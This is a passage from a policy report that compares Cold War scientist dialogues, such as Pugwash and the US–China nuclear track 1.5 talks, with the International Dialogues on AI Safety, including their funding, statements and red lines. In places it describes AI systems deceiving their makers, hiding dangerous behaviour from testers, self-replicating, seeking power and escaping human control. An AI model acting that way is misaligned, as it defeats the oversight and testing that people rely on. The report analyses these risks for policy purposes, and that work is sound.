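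An earlier letter supports this reading. In December 1961 the American chemist Linus Pauling (1961) suggested that the Soviet government invite American and British seismologists to work at its stations on ways of detecting underground explosions. Much the same idea succeeded 25 years later, when Velikhov backed it and Gorbachev wanted a test ban. Velikhov had been friends with Gorbachev since they were students and already advised the party on weapons technology, so he could take an idea from an unofficial meeting to Gorbachev without going through a ministry.

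The American government was less accommodating and would not let the visiting Soviet scientists see the sites of the American stations, because they did not represent their government, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that October. The vote in the House did not stop American tests. The Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987, and Congress did not pass a law to end American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but it has not come into force. The seismologists helped to weaken one argument against a ban, but the later decisions had many other causes.

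### Closed states and open states

Evangelista thinks that the centralisation of the Soviet state helps to explain the scientists' successes, even though officials controlled travel, publishing and access to the leadership. Outside ideas have trouble getting into such a state because only a few people can take them to the leaders. But once the leaders accept an idea, they can impose it on ministries that object. In an open state like the United States, almost anyone can get a hearing, but an idea's supporters then have to compete with many others and build a coalition large enough to survive votes, elections and lobbying.

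The events of 1986 fit this pattern. Velikhov needed to win over a few people, and American scientists were working in Kazakhstan within weeks. The same scientists quickly found supporters in Congress, but turning that support into law took six years and the end of the Cold War.

The years after 1989 are a better test of the argument, because the Soviet Union changed while many of the activists and their aims stayed the same. Evangelista found that as the political system opened up, the activists became freer to campaign but less able to get their policies adopted, which is what the argument predicts. But the economy also collapsed and the country broke up in those years, which would have made almost any policy harder to carry out.

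If the argument holds for AI, scientists' warnings will have different effects in China and the United States. In China, a dialogue might appear to achieve nothing for years and then contribute to a sudden change ordered by senior leaders. One participant whom those leaders trust would matter more than a dozen respected professors without access to them. In the United States, participants should find it easy to testify, publish and win over individual legislators, but hard to obtain a binding national rule that companies oppose. A change that began in Chinese ministries and spread slowly upwards, or a quick American law based mainly on scientists' advice, would be evidence against the argument.

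Evangelista is more cautious about China. Writing about nuclear weapons, he leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet physicists had, and whether China's leaders could overrule the rest of the security establishment if they took the scientists' advice. He also notes that Soviet leaders had a financial reason to limit the arms race, because their economy was smaller than America's and in relative decline from the 1970s. China's economy has been growing relative to America's, so its leaders may feel less need to slow down.

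A centralised government can also drop an idea as quickly as it adopted it. Even if Chinese leaders accepted the scientists' warnings and made policy based on them, American officials would have reason to ask how long that policy would last. Chinese officials could ask the same about an American policy, since the next president might cancel it.

### Whose ideas, and whose purposes

Emanuel Adler (1992) argues that scientists' influence went beyond any single treaty. *The emergence of cooperation* traces the whole idea of arms control, in which enemies cooperate to make their weapons less dangerous without giving them up, largely to an American epistemic community. Politicians selected some of the community's ideas, which then became established in the United States and spread abroad.

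On this account, the crucial discussions took place inside the United States. Around 1960, a seminar at Harvard and MIT brought together Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner, among others. Bundy and Wiesner soon became advisers to President Kennedy, and Kissinger later helped negotiate the 1972 agreements as Nixon's national security adviser, so all three could influence policy from inside the government. Pugwash mattered mainly as a way to introduce people in Moscow to ideas that Americans had already worked out.

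Adler also describes the arms control community as factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. Its members disagreed, but enough of them could support the same practical measures. Disagreement among AI scientists may not prevent them from having influence either. Those who argue about how likely a catastrophe is might still agree on tests that a model should pass before its release.

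Other historians pay more attention to what governments wanted from the meetings. The early Soviet leadership hoped that Pugwash would spread its foreign policy, and tried to control what its delegates said. Gordon Barrett's research on China, in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), describes a similar pattern. As Evangelista and colleagues summarise it, the Chinese government controlled its delegation and used it to pursue state interests, despite the rule that scientists took part as individuals. Lodovica Clavarino, a reviewer in the same discussion, concludes that historians should study how governments influenced the scientists as well as how the scientists influenced governments.

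Published reports could make this problem worse. At conferences in Yugoslavia in 1963 and Czechoslovakia in 1964, Pugwash working groups on Germany and central Europe wrote reports that sharply criticised the Western allies. Some people in the West took these as proof that the Eastern bloc had too much influence over Pugwash. Kraft shows that the criticism came partly from European scientists on both sides who wanted to discuss their own region's problems, but that explanation did little to improve Pugwash's reputation in Washington. Groups that publish joint statements risk the same suspicion whenever the text is closer to one government's position than the other's.

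Historians also disagree about how much the meetings achieved. Karnofsky, writing for a foundation interested in funding similar work, thought the historian Paul Rubinson made a fairly strong case for Pugwash's influence in a literature review. Kubbig (1998) calls the scientists Cold War icebreakers but finds clear limits to what they could do. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest". Part of the disagreement comes from the sources. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the conferences' privacy among the obstacles to research.

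The two kinds of history can be reconciled, because a government can send scientists abroad as propagandists and still learn from what they bring home. Soviet officials monitored Pugwash discussions for their own purposes, and in doing so encountered the American case against missile defence. But leaders acted on such ideas when they already had other reasons to, such as the cost of the arms race or the wish for better relations. The precedent supports the fairly narrow claim that scientists can supply a workable proposal, and the reasons for it, to leaders who are already looking for one.

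### Why AI is a harder case

When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other. Evangelista notes that Chinese and American contacts are far more extensive, so meetings between scientists are less special. This is especially true of AI, where researchers in both countries read the same papers within days. A Chinese official who wants to know why Western scientists fear losing control of AI can find out without a dialogue. The dialogues may still show how seriously the other side takes the danger, but they are less likely to be the only source of an important argument.

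Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, so a leader could order a stop to testing. But private companies in the United States and China now build the most capable AI systems and decide when to release them. A government that accepted the scientists' advice would still have to write rules and enforce them on companies that might know more about the systems than its officials do. China's government can probably put more direct pressure on its companies than the American government can, but it also wants them to succeed.

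Verification is also harder for AI. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground that seismometers can detect hundreds of kilometres away. Velikhov and the NRDC later arranged other demonstrations, including one in 1989 in which American scientists measured radiation from a real warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. A dangerous AI model gives off no comparable physical signal. The same data centre can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, and somebody can copy a finished model onto a few disks. A modern version of the 1962 black box might be a sealed recorder attached to AI chips, but inspectors would have to know where all the important chips were and be able to tell from the records what the chips had been doing. Companies and armed forces would also worry about what else the recorder revealed.

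Finally, AI scientists may be commercial rivals. Soviet and American physicists had divided loyalties, but they weren't trying to sell competing products to the same customers. An AI researcher may own shares in a company that would gain if a foreign competitor slowed down, so even a sincere warning can seem commercially motivated. A technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it a better product, which gives participants a reason to withhold some of the details that would be most useful to the other side. Velikhov had to overcome one government's secrecy, but an AI scientist who wants to share a safety method may also need an employer's permission.

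## Participants' reviews of US–Chinese nuclear dialogues

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts, military officers and officials met once or twice a year to discuss nuclear weapons. These meetings are the closest precedent for the AI dialogues in terms of the countries involved, and people from both sides later reviewed them. The reviewers largely agree that participants came to understand each other much better, but that the meetings never led to the regular nuclear talks between the two governments that the American side most wanted.

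### How the dialogue worked

The China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue met in Beijing, and a less formal companion series met in Hawaii. Each met 11 times, according to Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and a frequent participant. Yao's review is a chapter in *Taking Stock* (2020), edited by Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who attended most of the meetings.

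The US government paid for almost all of the dialogue. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, spent about $5 million over 15 years. For most of that time the American organisers were the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and the Naval Postgraduate School. Their Chinese partners were two think tanks affiliated with the PLA and the foreign ministry, according to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020). Santoro and Gromoll both took part in the dialogue, Santoro helped to organise it, and the same Pentagon agency sponsored their review.

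The first Beijing meeting had 29 participants, and later ones had more than 80. Serving officials and officers attended in a private capacity, which made the meetings track 1.5. Officers from the Second Artillery, the force that operates China's land-based missiles, did not attend at first. Later they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually they presented papers at the table.

The organisers consulted the Pentagon and the State Department before the meetings and briefed government and military staff afterwards, as Wheeler (2014) describes in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*. The second step of transfer, advice to officials, is therefore well documented on the American side. Wheeler wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon.

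The agenda included China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, American missile defences, American commitments to defend Japan and South Korea, and China's secrecy about its arsenal. Participants also discussed North Korea and how a crisis over Taiwan might escalate.

### What the participants learned

The American and Chinese participants first had to agree on what words meant. China's nuclear scientists translated "deterrence" as *weishe*, but in the PLA that word meant coercion. Chinese participants looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening deterrence. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that reaching a common understanding of such basic terms took four or five years.

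A separate group of American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in 2008. Chinese participants told Americans that this project, together with the dialogue's own sessions on definitions, had made China willing to lead work on a similar glossary for the five officially recognised nuclear powers. If they were right, unofficial talks influenced official language. This is the clearest example in the reviews of unofficial work reaching governments, although a glossary imposes no commitments on them.

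Other discussions corrected more dangerous misunderstandings. Some Chinese participants believed that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because the United States depends on satellites even for conventional operations and would have to back down. The Americans replied that such an attack would greatly escalate the conflict and could even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese participants seemed incredulous, and both sides began to take the subject more seriously.

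The Americans also learned from the dialogues. Wheeler reports that few of them had realised China worried about missile interceptors on ships near the American coast, where the US Navy did not normally expect to put them. Chinese participants revealed that their government had debated in 2008 whether to keep its no-first-use promise. After several rounds, according to Yao, the Americans stopped questioning whether the promise was genuine, although they still doubted that China would honour it in extreme circumstances.

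The dialogue also made Chinese organisations talk to each other. Li Bin, a former Chinese nuclear weapons scientist who now teaches at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (Li, 2011) that experts from the Second Artillery and other bodies gathered before each meeting to compare their positions. An AI dialogue could have a similar effect if Chinese ministries and laboratories that rarely discuss safety together had to prepare for it jointly.

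Participants' reviews are good evidence for this kind of learning, because the reviewers saw the talks firsthand and those from both countries describe much the same changes. The reviews are less reliable on how valuable the learning was, since nearly all the reviewers wanted the dialogue to continue. Wheeler, writing for a study that Congress had ordered, was more reserved. He called the talks' contribution to American understanding of China's nuclear plans "modest and slow", but still recommended continuing them.

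### Strategic stability and mutual vulnerability

The longest disagreement was about two terms that participants eventually understood quite well. Americans generally call a relationship *strategically stable* if neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons in a crisis or to start an arms race. Chinese participants at first applied the term to the whole relationship between the two countries, and wondered whether Americans who wanted stability were actually trying to prevent China's rise.

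*Mutual vulnerability* means that each country could still do terrible damage to the other after suffering a nuclear attack. China wanted the United States to accept this officially because it feared that American weapons and missile defences would together leave it unable to retaliate.

This was the problem American scientists had raised with their Soviet colleagues in the 1960s, but it was worse for a country with a small arsenal. American officials often said their defences were too limited to stop a large Chinese attack. That did not reassure China, which planned to retaliate with the few missiles it had left after a first strike. China could build more missiles so that enough would survive and get through, but that would look to Americans like the start of an arms race.

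American participants, some of them very senior, readily told their Chinese counterparts that mutual vulnerability was already an "objective fact". But they said no president could announce it to Congress, the public and allies that rely on American protection, such as Japan. Some American policymakers also feared that Chinese leaders would see the announcement as weakness and take more risks in a crisis.

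Yao lists mutual vulnerability among the points on which participants in the dialogue reached some consensus. They did not get their governments to acknowledge it, and in 2020 Roberts observed that the US government had still not answered China's question.

The two governments also changed their minds at different times. The Obama administration offered official talks on strategic stability, but Beijing didn't want them. Chinese experts later became more comfortable with the American concept of stability, just as the Trump administration was dropping it.

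In Roberts's volume, Li proposes a bargain that accounts for the difference in size between the two arsenals. The United States would assure China that it does not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would assure the United States that it does not intend to match the number of American weapons. Li calls the aim "asymmetrical strategic stability". Other Chinese participants supported it as a focus for future talks, but the two governments have made no such bargain.

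A shared vocabulary helped the experts see that their governments wanted incompatible things. American and Chinese AI scientists could similarly agree on what "loss of control" means and how to test for it, even if each government still refused to accept limits on its own systems.

### Advice that neither government took

In at least one case, Chinese leaders apparently heard their experts' advice and rejected it. Roberts reports that Chinese experts seemed unanimous in wanting to accept the American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, but that the Communist Party turned the idea down. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

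The Americans heard this from Chinese colleagues, who may have wanted to seem more accommodating than their government. But Yao also wrote that official talks were necessary, which makes the account more credible. The account also fits Evangelista's argument that in centralised states, an idea may have no effect until the top leaders accept it.

It also counts against a prediction Li made in 2011. Li compared China's nuclear weapons scientists, who were eager to attend international dialogues, with the Second Artillery, which was reluctant. Both did secret work and had faced foreign pressure to take part, so Li attributed the difference to expertise. The scientists had attended international meetings since the late 1980s, and some had trained at American universities. Li expected that as the Second Artillery gained similar experience, the US and Chinese militaries would be able to develop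 high-level talks "in the near future".

The Second Artillery became more active in the dialogue, but the official talks did not follow. Expertise may therefore make an organisation more willing to join unofficial meetings without affecting what national leaders decide. Li also compared only two organisations, and the one that operates the missiles may have had more to fear from questions about them.

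Li gives a more encouraging example, saying that exchanges between the two countries proved important during the negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996. Li served on China's delegation and so could have seen any influence at first hand. But Li counts official and unofficial exchanges together and does not identify a decision that the unofficial ones changed. If the unofficial exchanges helped, they did so when governments were already negotiating and had a use for technical ideas.

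The US government did not make much use of the dialogue's findings either. Roberts says the dialogue informed American policy, but gives no example of a policy that changed. He writes that American policy "has not been adaptive" to what participants learned. For instance, they found out why China dismissed American assurances about missile defence, but Washington did not revise them.

One proposal from the talks was never carried out. In 2010 Hu Side, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, made a suggestion about missile defence. The following year Linton Brooks, a former American ambassador, expanded it into a plan for government experts from both countries to spend several days analysing how well American defences would work against Chinese missiles. In 2020 another American participant, Lewis Dunn, listed a joint study of missile defence among the two sides' missed opportunities. Wheeler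 had already complained that there were "no good mechanisms" for turning even modest ideas from such talks into government action.

Two years after the review with Gromoll, Santoro called the question of the dialogues' real impact "most certainly unanswerable" in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022). That may be too pessimistic, since Soviet archives eventually helped historians with similar questions. But participants can't answer it from their own experience, because they usually don't know what else officials heard or why leaders made their decisions.

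Participants also could not always predict what their own leaders would do. Chinese participants insisted that China would not seek as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and that American fears of a "sprint to parity" were unfounded. In 2021 evidence emerged that China was building more than 100 new missile silos. The speed of the build-up would probably have surprised an American who relied on their reassurances, although the silos did not prove them wrong about parity, and they had often warned that American missile defences could drive China to build a larger force.

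The same caution applies to AI. A Chinese scientist who says that Beijing does not want a race may be sincere and well informed, but can't promise that China's leaders will agree next year.

### Whether unofficial talks replaced official ones

Some Americans came to suspect that the dialogue was making official talks less likely. After Americans repeatedly asked for official talks, Chinese participants began to say that such talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a successful unofficial channel. If China could learn what it wanted from the track 1.5 dialogue without being bound by its answers, it had less reason to agree to official talks.

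Santoro and Gromoll describe two episodes that fit this suspicion. In 2010 the US government offered China a detailed official briefing on its new nuclear strategy. China declined, and Santoro and Gromoll assume it was confident of getting the information elsewhere. China later refused an official technical briefing on THAAD, an American missile defence system planned for South Korea. But Chinese participants heard a briefing on THAAD at the unofficial dialogue and asked detailed questions.

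The US government warned for several years that it might stop supporting the dialogue if China would not agree to official talks. China did not hold the Beijing meetings planned for 2018 and 2019, and fewer senior people came to Hawaii. The Pentagon agency withdrew its support in 2019 and formally ended the dialogue early in 2020.

Yao explains the decline differently. China postponed the 2018 meeting because the United States had imposed sanctions on the PLA's weapons development department and its head. Chinese participants had trouble getting American visas, and officials harassed some of them at American airports. At a joint review in September 2020, Chinese experts argued that the dialogue was useful to both sides even without official talks, and that an unrealistic American hope for such talks had hindered it.

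The closure was a rough test of the substitution theory. If the unofficial dialogue had been the main thing keeping China away from official talks, China should have become more willing to hold them after the dialogue ended. But the two governments held no official arms control talks until November 2023, more than three years later. The test is far from conclusive, because worsening relations and the pandemic, which had stopped most travel, could also have delayed talks.

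Earlier events also count against the theory. In 1997, seven years before the dialogue began, Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed to hold high-level nuclear talks, but China then proved reluctant. Chinese participants gave other reasons for refusing. They expected Americans to press them for details of their forces, thought secrecy protected a small arsenal, and did not want nuclear weapons to dominate US–Chinese relations as they had dominated relations between Washington and Moscow. Li argues that track 1.5 gave Second Artillery officers the confidence to take part in official talks, and rejects the idea that it made them reluctant. The unofficial dialogue was probably a convenient excuse for a refusal China would have made anyway.

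There is little evidence that the unofficial dialogue helped start official talks either. The two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon in April 2008, but Yao traces it partly to repeated American requests after President Bush raised the subject at a 2006 summit. China postponed the next session later that year because of an American arms sale to Taiwan. The unofficial meetings usually went ahead despite such sales, so they at least kept a channel open when official contacts stopped.

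For IDAIS, this suggests that continuing to meet while official talks are stalled carries little risk. The risk would be greater if the scientists gave a government information that it could otherwise get only by negotiating. Canceling a useful dialogue to try to force a government into official talks would also be a mistake, because the one clear attempt failed.

### Official talks since 2023

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss arms control and nonproliferation. Veterans of the unofficial dialogue may have helped prepare the officials, but a simpler explanation for the meeting is that both governments were trying to repair relations before Presidents Biden and Xi met in California later that month. In July 2024, before a second round, China suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which had also interrupted the official contacts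 in 2008.

Little progress followed until 2026, apart from the two presidents' November 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Perry World House notes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). During Xi's visit to the United States in September, President Trump argued for three-way arms control talks with Russia, according to the White House.

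The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported that China's embassy in Washington replied in October that consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions, particularly by respecting China's key interests. For years, Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogue had similarly said that official talks would begin "when the conditions are ripe", without explaining what they were.

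China's position may be softening. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the two governments were considering visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea the Trump administration was promoting. Such visits would involve much more openness than the dialogue achieved. The Arms Control Association reported in December, in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), that the two countries and Russia were to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

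The push for these talks seems to have come mainly from the White House, but unofficial meetings have continued. In November 2026 former senior American officials and experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, met Chinese counterparts in Beijing and discussed how to prevent the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, NTI reported. If official talks begin, proposals from such meetings will have a better chance of reaching negotiators than Brooks's plan had in 2011.

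## What the International Dialogues on AI Safety have said, and who signed

The US government paid for almost all of the nuclear dialogue with China, and ended it by withdrawing the money. IDAIS receives money from private donors. Its participants sign a public statement at each meeting, so outsiders can compare what the scientists asked for in 2023 with what they asked for in 2026, and see who signed.

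### Who organises and pays for the meetings

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang gave the series its prestige but do not run it. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and is now an independent non-profit. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board in a personal capacity, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

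*Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants to the forum, worth $1,167,513, from Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Karnofsky looked into the history of Pugwash. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $500,000 in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of gifts, *Initiative Committee*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026. Together the grants come to about $2.1 million, less than half of what the Pentagon spent on the nuclear dialogue. The forum says it takes no money from AI companies, but Tallinn was an early investor in one, Anthropic.

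Each meeting lasts two to four days. The participants discuss the risks, draft a statement and usually present it to leaders in government or industry. In Venice they spent the first day on subjects such as early-warning thresholds and ways to verify an agreement. On the second day they presented their statement to a group of policymakers, joined by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In Beijing and Shanghai they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, was at the Beijing session, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

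The organisers themselves reported that officials there "expressed enthusiasm", and officials meeting several world-famous scientists would probably have been polite about their proposal anyway.

IDAIS has met twice in China, twice in England and once in Italy, but never in the United States. The organisers describe sessions with officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none with American officials. IDAIS may therefore have the asymmetry that hindered transfer in Çuhadar's study.

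### The advice the organisers had in 2023

Guest, Aird and Heide published their guide for organisers of AI safety dialogues on 31 October 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement. Heide signed that statement, handled the press for it, and now heads the Safe AI Forum. The guide is therefore a poor independent standard for judging IDAIS, but it shows what worried one of the organisers at the start.

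Like Kelman, Guest and colleagues recommend that nobody reveal who said what. They are less sure about hiding who attended, and suggest that organisers could name only some participants. IDAIS similarly names everyone who signs, but not the officials who hear the proposals. Outsiders also can't tell how many participants refused to sign, a number that would help show how much real agreement there was.

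Guest and colleagues suggest meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has mostly ignored this, perhaps because senior Chinese officials are more likely to attend a session in Beijing than one in Geneva. But it has followed their advice to include other countries, which they hoped would make the meetings look less like a contest between the United States and China.

They also advise organisers not to spend much time on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks. People tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose, and this can crowd out discussion of accidents that would hurt everyone. The 2026 London meeting was largely about cyberattacks, but the participants wrote only about attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. This let Chinese and American scientists discuss hacking without accusing each other's governments of it.

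### Oxford, Beijing and Venice

The table summarises the five statements.

| Meeting | Main danger | Main requests to developers | Main requests to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse, and future systems that escape human control | Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Register powerful models and require outside audits |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control as AI nears human intelligence | Show that models will not cross five red lines | Make access to markets depend on common standards |
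| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that could come "at any time" | Make a detailed case that a powerful model is safe | Set up an international body and pay for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Existing systems that deceive their makers | Test models before and after release, and design them to be safe from the start | Agree on red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Delay risky releases and check who uses the most dangerous capabilities | Recognise the common threat, protect infrastructure and learn to test models |

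The full Oxford text appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Its 19 signatories wrote that users could easily bypass the safety filters on existing models, and that such models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control. They concluded in English that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but wrote in Chinese that it will pose one.

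They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and define red lines. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. A developer could do this if the model ran only on its own computers, but nobody would know where all the copies of an *open-weight* model were, because anyone can download and run one.

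In their best-known request, the Oxford signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They did not explain why a third was the right amount or define safety research. A company that spends $9 billion on AI research and development would need to spend at least $3 billion of it on safety, but it could meet much of that target by relabelling work it already does to make its products reliable.

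Five months later in Beijing, the scientists wrote out the red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
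- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Enforcing the other four red lines depends on the last one, because a test for dangerous behaviour is useless if the model can hide that behaviour from the testers.

What the lines forbid depends largely on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which the scientists left for later work to define. The line on self-improvement is also less clear than it looks. Suppose a model writes most of the training code for its successor, and an engineer approves the code after a quick look. The company could say it had respected the line because a human gave explicit approval and some help, even though the engineer may not have understood what the code would do.

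The signatories proposed a stronger penalty in Beijing than in Oxford. International auditors would check each country's rules, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. The penalty would lower the payoff from racing in the game described earlier, which is necessary if governments believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But the United States and China would both have to let foreigners judge their regulations, and the scientists did not explain why either would do so.

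In Venice, the participants tried to turn the red lines into a procedure. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals.

The first was for agreements and institutions to prepare for emergencies. National AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to a disaster. They would also agree on "tripwires", signs of danger that would trigger action.

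The second was a "safety assurance framework", built around early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model might cross or come close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. The signatories wanted this because tests give only a rough picture of a model. Tests can show that a model behaves dangerously in some situation, but they can't show that it never will.

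The third was independent research on safety and verification. The scientists wanted methods that would let a government check what a developer claims about a model without learning its commercial secrets. Later, governments might use the same methods to check each other, for example using features built into AI chips. A reliable way to check would greatly change an American official's estimate of what China will do, which a signature on a joint statement may barely affect.

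In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels called the Venice statement the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. The Oxford signatories had already called AI safety "a global public good" in English, but the Chinese version of their statement called it a shared global interest. The Chinese version of the Venice statement uses the economic term for a public good. Tracing the Venice meeting's influence in later Chinese documents would therefore mean searching for that Chinese term and checking whether officials were using it before September 2024.

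The text that Gardels printed also differs from the version that IDAIS published. Gardels's copy says the new research funds should eventually reach "a third" of AI research and development spending, while the IDAIS version says "a significant fraction". Gardels's copy describes a safety case as showing a low probability of harm, but the IDAIS version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The participants apparently revised the text around the time of the meeting. If the IDAIS version is the later one, they dropped the spending figure but asked for stricter proof of safety.

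### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai statement said that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and it described examples. Earlier statements had focused on what AI might do. The signatories asked developers to test systems thoroughly for safety, try to provoke bad behaviour before release, and monitor the systems afterwards. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify, supported by an international body, and for research on systems that are safe by design.

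The fifth Beijing red line, also about deception, forbids a system from consistently misleading people. The Shanghai evidence did not necessarily show that a model had crossed it, because a model that deceives its makers in some experiments may not do so consistently. The scientists still needed to say how much deception would be too much and what governments should do if they found it.

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced the most detailed requests. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, published the participants' statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They predicted that within a year, non-state actors with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously possessed. They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could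 stop it from affecting whole societies. Few of the earlier warnings had such a near deadline, and it should be possible to judge by the spring of 2027 whether this prediction was right.

The scientists asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to put these into a legal agreement rather than rely on voluntary promises. People who defend computer systems would get early access to new models so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous capabilities. For biology, they wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and stricter supervision for more dangerous models, as laboratories have for more dangerous microbes.

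For open-weight models, the signatories asked developers to try removing the most dangerous biological information from training data. They acknowledged that this would only slow the spread of dangerous biological capabilities, but said delay mattered most for these models because nobody can recall one after its release. Such rules would heavily affect Chinese companies, which release many of the strongest open-weight models. Identity checks would mostly affect companies that keep their models on their own computers, as the leading American ones do. Each country's signatories were therefore asking for measures that would affect their own country's companies.

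The English and Chinese versions differ in ways that could matter to a government:

- In English, the main recommendation is that states recognise the common threat and "commit to prevention efforts". In Chinese, it is that they commit to working *together* to prevent the threats. A government could satisfy the English sentence alone, although the scientists ask for coordination elsewhere in both versions.
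- In English, "non-state actors" include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In Chinese, they are actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign networks on a government's orders could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one.
- The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake. The Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

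The figures look like mistakes in translation. The definition would be a serious problem in a treaty, because governments often disagree about whether a group of hackers works for a state. Participants in the nuclear dialogue took years to agree on a few basic terms, while Tsinghua University reports that the London participants drafted and signed their text in three days.

### Why the statements changed

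The scientists' requests became more practical over time. A ministry would have trouble enforcing a ban on systems that unduly seek power, but within a month it could require DNA orders to be screened. The London statement said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. The Oxford statement had referred only to "leading AI nations", and the Beijing and Venice statements had not singled out any countries.

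Other parts of the message became milder. The Oxford and Beijing signatories warned of existential risk, a term that does not appear in the Venice or London texts. The London signatories did not ask for a fixed share of research spending, and they did not mention loss of control until the final paragraph, as one of the broader dangers ahead.

Some of the changes between statements look like learning. In Oxford the scientists wanted operators to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, including by implication copies of open-weight models. By London they accepted that nobody could recall an open-weight model once it was released, and asked for checks before release. The Venice thresholds also addressed a problem with the Beijing red lines, which gave regulators no warning that a model was getting close to one.

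New events probably explain most of the change in subject. The London signatories reported that the best models could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. AI scientists meeting that April would have seemed out of touch if they had ignored this. Biologists and security experts had also already made much of the argument about biology. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, an earlier text that Yao also signed, warned that AI could "raise the ceiling" on the harm a person could do and help design pathogens more dangerous than those in nature. The London statement makes both points in similar words.

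The scientists probably presented the subject partly with the aim of being acceptable to governments. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks applied to every AI system, including those of armies and intelligence agencies, while the London statement is about attacks by others. The American and Chinese governments would find it very hard to accept a rule against autonomous hacking by their own agencies, but both have reason to fear a criminal who can shut down a power station.

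Officials on both sides soon expressed the same fear. In June 2026 the heads of cybersecurity agencies from the United States and four allies warned that AI was making cyberattacks easier, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*. In July the chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai named threats to critical infrastructure among the risks of advanced AI. These statements came too late to show what governments believed before the London meeting, but they suggest that the scientists had chosen a danger that officials on both sides could discuss in public.

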